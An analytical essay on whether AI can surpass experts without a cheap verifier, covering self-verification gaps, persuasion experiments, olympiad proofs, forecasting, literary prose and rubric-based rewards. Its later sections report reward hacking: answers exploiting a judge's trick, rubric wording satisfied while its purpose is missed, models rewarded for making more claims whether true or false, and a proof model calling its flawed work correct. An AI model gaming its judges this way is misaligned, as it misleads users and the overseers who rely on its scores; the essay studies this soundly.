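How far a model can improve without an outside verifier depends on its generator–verifier gap. Song and colleagues found that this gap varies widely between tasks. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 was right 8.8% of the time. After it discarded the answers it judged wrong, 25.8% of the rest were right. On trivia questions, it was right 41% of the time, and the same procedure added less than one percentage point.

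The trivia result is what we might expect, since someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't tell whether "Sydney" is correct. The Sudoku result is more surprising. A short program can check a Sudoku perfectly, but smaller versions of Qwen-2 couldn't do so reliably and gained essentially nothing. A model may therefore be unable to carry out a check even when an easy one exists.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which found the same contrast between logic and factual recall across 37 models, measures the benefit of a judge as

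verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

Models that judged their own answers were closer to the second case. They tended to accept their own mistakes, and judges from other model families were more useful. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the ones they were judging. This is the same problem of shared errors that arises with experts.

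Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, perhaps because they had already corrected many of the errors that a second look would have caught. Models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The small gain therefore doesn't show that these models can't check their answers.

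Models can sometimes recognise facts they can't recall, which also qualifies the claim that they can't improve on factual recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and further training usually closed the gap. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

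A model could therefore use self-checking to recover facts that it has half learned, but not facts missing from its sources. For example, it has no way to recognise the score of a game that no text mentions. Checking its answers with a second model may not help much either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored above 90% on stock-market prices, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

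These findings fit the necessity argument, because self-improvement stops where the model can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. But they concern only models that learn from their own answers. A model that pools the work of many people, or transfers skills from other tasks, is not limited in the same way.

### Does text check a language model?

Sutton's principle is that an AI can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge. He was criticising databases that people filled with facts and corrected by hand. Language models seem at first to conflict with the principle, because they hold far more knowledge than any such database, and nobody entered it as a list of facts or reviewed it item by item.

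A defender can reply that the training text served as the check. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that comes next in the text, and its penalty is −ln(*p*). If it gives "Paris" a probability of 20% after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 1.61, which falls to 0.05 once training has raised the probability to 95%. The process needs no human judge, much as Sutton wanted.

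Critics can answer that this checks agreement with the text, not truth. Suppose that 60% of the texts about a medicine repeat a myth and 40% state the truth. A model that copies those proportions has an average penalty of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that states the truth 99% of the time and the myth 1% of the time has an average penalty of 2.77. Training therefore pushes the second model to state the truth less often.

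The critics are right about texts that record what people believe, but some texts record what happened. A medical case report may list a patient's symptoms and then give the result of a biopsy. The doctor who wrote it learned the result from a laboratory, but a model that predicts the result from the symptoms has to do something the doctor may have been unable to do. Imitating a text therefore doesn't always mean aiming at its author's level of skill, which is a problem for the first step of the necessity argument. It doesn't refute the necessity version, because the biopsy is a check whose result reached the model in writing.

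Language models therefore satisfy Sutton's principle fairly well when they create knowledge from text that records measurements and outcomes, but badly when the text repeats opinions. If the principle requires a check on truth in every case, language models are a counterexample, because they have also learned many correct facts from texts that merely assert them.

The part about maintaining knowledge has better support. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on sentences with a new answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but still confirmed the old answer, as well as the new one, when shown it. The training sentences never stated that the old answer was now false, and the models did not infer it. Training on unrelated facts also made the models much worse at producing what they had learned earlier, though their ability to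 recognise it declined more slowly.

These models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, but leading models showed traces of the same problem. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a false claim about a song's chart position when the song had held that position a week earlier or later. A model that can look facts up may avoid some of these errors by checking its memory against an outside source. But Davidson and colleagues caution that language models write a growing share of those sources, so a model's memory and the page it consults may contain the same mistake.

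## Has AI passed the best humans where checking is costly?

Counterexamples to the necessity version are most likely to come from tasks where judging an answer takes hours of an expert's time or months of waiting. AI systems have recently done well at four such tasks, namely persuasion, written proofs, forecasting and literary prose. How much each result counts against the necessity version depends on who the human opponents were and what signal was used to train the system.

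### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the changes in rating below are relative to that group.

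| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policy proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and later practised against the AI that had beaten them. Even so, none of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

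In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6p per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The experiments also covered only text conversations between strangers. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people tested.

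The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It sent 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The argument for necessity depends on the premise that a system can beat experts only by preferring answers they wouldn't give. Here the AI apparently won by giving more of the same kind of answer. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

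The researchers used commercial models without training them to persuade, and instructed them to rely on information, the strategy that earlier research had found most effective. Training against real conversations would have been expensive, though a large company could have afforded it. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. Scoring 5.3 million attempts, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in mathematics, would have cost about £15 million and taken 1.2 million hours of people's time.

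Persuasion is therefore a good counterexample to narrow necessity, which requires a cheap automatic check on the same kind of task. The main doubt is that a company may have used an automatic measure of persuasiveness in training, since AI companies don't publish everything about how they train their models. Persuasion doesn't refute broad necessity, which requires only a signal that correlates with quality. Chat models usually train on people's preferences between answers, and people may well prefer answers that convince them. The research behind the prompting strategy had also measured how far conversations changed people's minds, so human reactions had already guided attempts at this task.

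### Written proofs

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Graders can't mark these proofs with an answer key. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Alexander Wei of OpenAI (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law) said that progress on such proofs required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

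The result doesn't refute either necessity claim, because the models had not passed the best humans. Five contestants got full marks that year. Epoch AI's *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam unusually had only one hard problem, and neither model solved it. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team described its methods only in general terms, as general-purpose reinforcement learning with hours of computation per problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward came from a learned judge, human grades or something else.

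The two scores also came from different graders. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark each of its proofs and required them to agree. *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* explains that official marking also relies on confidential marking schemes and on discussion between coordinators to keep the marks consistent. An official mark covers only the proof. The IMO's president says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation can't validate the methods, the amount of computation or whether humans helped.

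In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, announced that their AI models had scored full marks, 42 points, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. Deedy Das, an investor, said that four other models got full marks when he gave them the problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), citing unnamed analysts, reports that IMO organisers graded only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu entries, while AI agents based on Claude graded the other four.

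A model with a perfect score has matched the best contestants, but the exam can't measure whether it is better than them. AI's solutions to open research problems are stronger evidence of superhuman mathematics, but many come with Lean proofs, which can be checked automatically.

AI has a clearer lead over people in the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and the training signal is known. Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120, against a top human score of 90. Three things weaken the comparison: DeepSeek's own experts marked the proofs, the 2024 problems had been public for nearly a year, and the human competitors were undergraduates working under a time limit, not the world's best mathematicians. The system also used a lot of computation. For each hard problem, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision,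 and then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds.

DeepSeek trained the model against a judge model that had learned from expert grades. Broad necessity allows that kind of training signal. The case refutes narrow necessity only if the judge was too inaccurate to count as an easy check.

### How well can models check proofs?

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on this kind of judging. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions. Mathematical experts then marked all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error or used a result without proper justification. The marking took more than 500 hours, an average of over two and a half hours per solution, which shows why developers can't have people mark millions of training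 attempts.

The main score, balanced accuracy, averages how often a judge accepts correct work and how often it rejects incorrect work. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. On whole solutions, GPT-5 scored 89.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.7% and GPT-4.1 58.9%. Weak judges tended to accept nearly everything. GPT-4.1's published scores on single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 14% of incorrect ones.

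Even a judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of incorrect ones may mislead a model on hard problems, which the model rarely solves. A tenth of the judge's rewards go to incorrect proofs when half of all proofs are correct, but about two thirds do when only 5% are correct.

DeepSeek dealt with this by judging each proof many times, which catches flaws that a single pass would occasionally miss. It reports that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' verdicts. Its judge may come close to being an easy check on competition problems, and newer models are probably better judges than those of 2025. The Putnam result is therefore weaker evidence against narrow necessity than persuasion is.

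In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, one commenter objects that proofs are not good examples of hard-to-verify tasks. The objection seems half right, because checking an informal proof takes expert time, but the experts usually end up agreeing, as OpenAI's three graders did on every proof. Success on proofs therefore shows that AI can do without an answer key, but it is much weaker evidence about work on which experts disagree.

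### Forecasting

Judging a forecast seems to require waiting for the outcome. Entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimate the chances of events over about four months. An AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that such a system is usually a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process.

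The win came early, since Metaculus (2026) still had its professional forecasters ahead of AI in February and projected that AI could surpass them by mid-2027. But the hundreds of people who can enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results". The piece also reports a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, which is impressive but not superhuman.

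Even if AI were clearly ahead at forecasting, that would not refute narrow necessity, because developers can test forecasts without waiting for future events. They can give a system only the information available before some past event, ask for a forecast and score it against the known result. Hindustan Times describes forecasting companies doing this repeatedly on the same questions to see how changes to a system's instructions and data affect its predictions. A program could score thousands of such forecasts in seconds.

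This substitute has two weaknesses. A language model may already know the result from its training text, so developers need questions about events that happened after that text ends. And one outcome reveals little about the quality of a forecast. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. A common penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalties are:

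70% forecast: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

60% forecast: 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

On any one question, the worse forecaster beats the better one 30% of the time. It would take about 340 such questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to be twice its standard error. This noise matters less in training, where developers can use many past questions, than in a contest with a few dozen.

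Some forecasts have no such substitute. One example is a conditional question, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if a certain party wins the next election. If the party loses, nobody can ever score the answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed thought AI was still behind top human forecasters on such questions. This fits both the necessity and weak versions, though the AI systems may have misinterpreted the conditional questions.

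### Literary prose

Two studies of literary writing show that results can depend heavily on who judges and how the model learned. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers together made 10,920 comparisons between passages by trained writers and passages by AI models. When the models worked only from a prompt, the MFA readers favoured the human passages for quality by odds of nearly 8 to 1, while general readers favoured the AI passages by 1.8 to 1.

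The MFA readers also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the MFA readers scored 0.41 and the general readers 0.08. If each passage in a pair were equally likely to win, two MFA readers would agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. A general reader's choice therefore reflects that reader's own taste much more than any quality that readers recognise in common.

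In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts stopped preferring human prose once models were trained on a particular author's books. Both expert and general readers preferred these models' writing to that of MFA-trained writers. The experts' preferences moved towards AI by about 45 percentage points for quality and 53 for faithfulness to the author's style. One suggested explanation is that the extra training removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornamental language that experts had used to recognise AI writing.

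This case interests critics of broad necessity because the models improved through imitation, which doesn't score a model's own attempts, but it isn't a counterexample yet. The models beat trained writers at a task that rewarded closeness to a particular author, but the best person at that task is presumably the author. The models' earlier training may also have included human preferences about writing. A stronger test would start with a model that had never trained on preferences or rewards, train it on novels by imitation alone, and have experts compare its original fiction with new work by leading novelists.

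### Rubrics in place of answer keys

Developers who want to go beyond imitation on such tasks often replace the missing answer key with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share of the criteria met. If *c* is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the criterion's weight, then

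reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose someone asks what to do about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an ambulance, 3 for explaining why and 2 for warning against driving. An answer that advises an ambulance and warns against driving but doesn't explain why earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the special case of this method in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

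The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. One group used exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open-ended ones, and the combination did better than either reward alone. Another used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics that checking against an answer key would have missed.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also used a rubric, under which its judge gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. At first, the model that wrote the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the judge could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it assess each proof it wrote, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. For a worthless proof, the model could still receive 0.24 if it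 accurately described the flaws, but it received nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. With this training, the model usually identified the real problems in the proofs it couldn't complete.

### What happens when a model trains hard against a judge?

An answer can satisfy a rubric's wording but miss its purpose. For example, an answer about chest pain could meet a criterion for advising the patient to call an ambulance, yet suggest resting for an hour first. The rubric writer could add a penalty for suggesting delay, but only after thinking of that possibility.

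Such mistakes matter more as a model searches harder for high scores. Suppose that a judge gives honest answers at most 9 out of 10 but gives 10 to any answer that uses a certain trick, and that one answer in 1,000 uses it. A developer generates a batch of answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Chance that the trick wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

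The judge is equally accurate in every row, but more searching makes its mistake more likely to decide the result. In reinforcement learning, each reward for the trick would also make it more common, as probably happened with DeepSeek's preference judge.

A judge can also have faults that don't show up in the accuracy of its grades, such as inventing flaws in a proof. Shao and colleagues added the second model to review their proof judge's criticisms. The average quality of those criticisms, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

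Training can also neglect whatever the reward leaves out. Alexander Wei called the style of his model's Olympiad proofs "a little atrocious" and said his small team had not put much work into readability. The graders accepted the proofs as correct, so the style did not lower the score.

Human judges don't solve the problem, because models can learn to exploit people's mistakes as well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Training a model on those ratings would have rewarded it for making more claims, with little extra reward for making true ones.

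### Is a human rating a check?

A defender of the necessity version can reply that these systems did have checks, because human ratings and learned judges are both ways of telling good answers from bad. How much the reply achieves depends on which version it defends:

| Case | Narrow, if learned judges don't count | Narrow, if they do | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Refuted, unless developers privately used an automatic measure | Unclear, since a judge of general preferences may track persuasion poorly | Survives |
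| Putnam proofs | Refuted, if beating the student entrants is enough | Survives | Survives |
| Forecasting | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Literary prose | No counterexample yet | No counterexample yet | No counterexample yet |

The reply is fair for broad necessity, which was always meant to include ratings by people and models. It works for narrow necessity only if the judge is automatic, quick and accurate. DeepSeek's proof judge may qualify. People who talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes and then fill in a questionnaire don't, and neither does a judge of general helpfulness if its ratings barely track whether answers change people's minds. A defender who counts every rating as a check is defending only broad necessity.

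The broad version is also much less useful for predicting what AI will do. Under narrow necessity, a novelist could expect to stay ahead of AI as long as no program could measure the quality of a novel. Broad necessity doesn't support that expectation, because readers can rate chapters and developers can train an AI judge on the ratings. It still makes one falsifiable prediction, that imitation alone will never produce a superhuman novelist.

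### When nobody can check the result

Showing that a system is superhuman takes far fewer checks than training it. At £2.80 each, the nearly 19,000 conversations in the persuasion experiments would have cost about £53,000 in participants' pay, compared with about £15 million for a training run of 5.3 million conversations. Clear counterexamples to narrow necessity can therefore appear only where people can afford thousands of checks but not millions. Developers would probably have trained on a cheaper check, and nobody could use a much more expensive one to show that the AI was better than people.

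Written proofs are already hard for people to grade. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, says he can't grade its proofs even though he studied mathematics at university. The team could hire medallists who can, but there may be nobody who can grade work beyond the best experts. Time also limits testing because, as Brown points out, a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours to test.

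Some tasks avoid this problem because the result is easier to recognise than to produce. A voter doesn't need to be a champion debater to report a change of mind, and a mathematician can often follow a proof that she couldn't have found. Nobody can recognise a good 30-year economic plan in this way, so an AI might already write better plans than any economist while panels of economists still prefer their colleagues' plans.

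Evidence against narrow necessity can also make later evidence harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the persuasion researchers work, doesn't let them share most of the transcripts, partly because developers could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train more persuasive models. If developers trained on such data, a superhuman persuader would no longer be evidence that AI can surpass people at persuasion without a check on it.

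The small number of clear counterexamples therefore supports the necessity version only modestly. Suppose that AI were already superhuman at 10 of 50 tasks that are hard to check, and that researchers could test only five of the 50, chosen at random. Even if every test gave the right answer, there would be a 31% chance that the researchers found no counterexamples.
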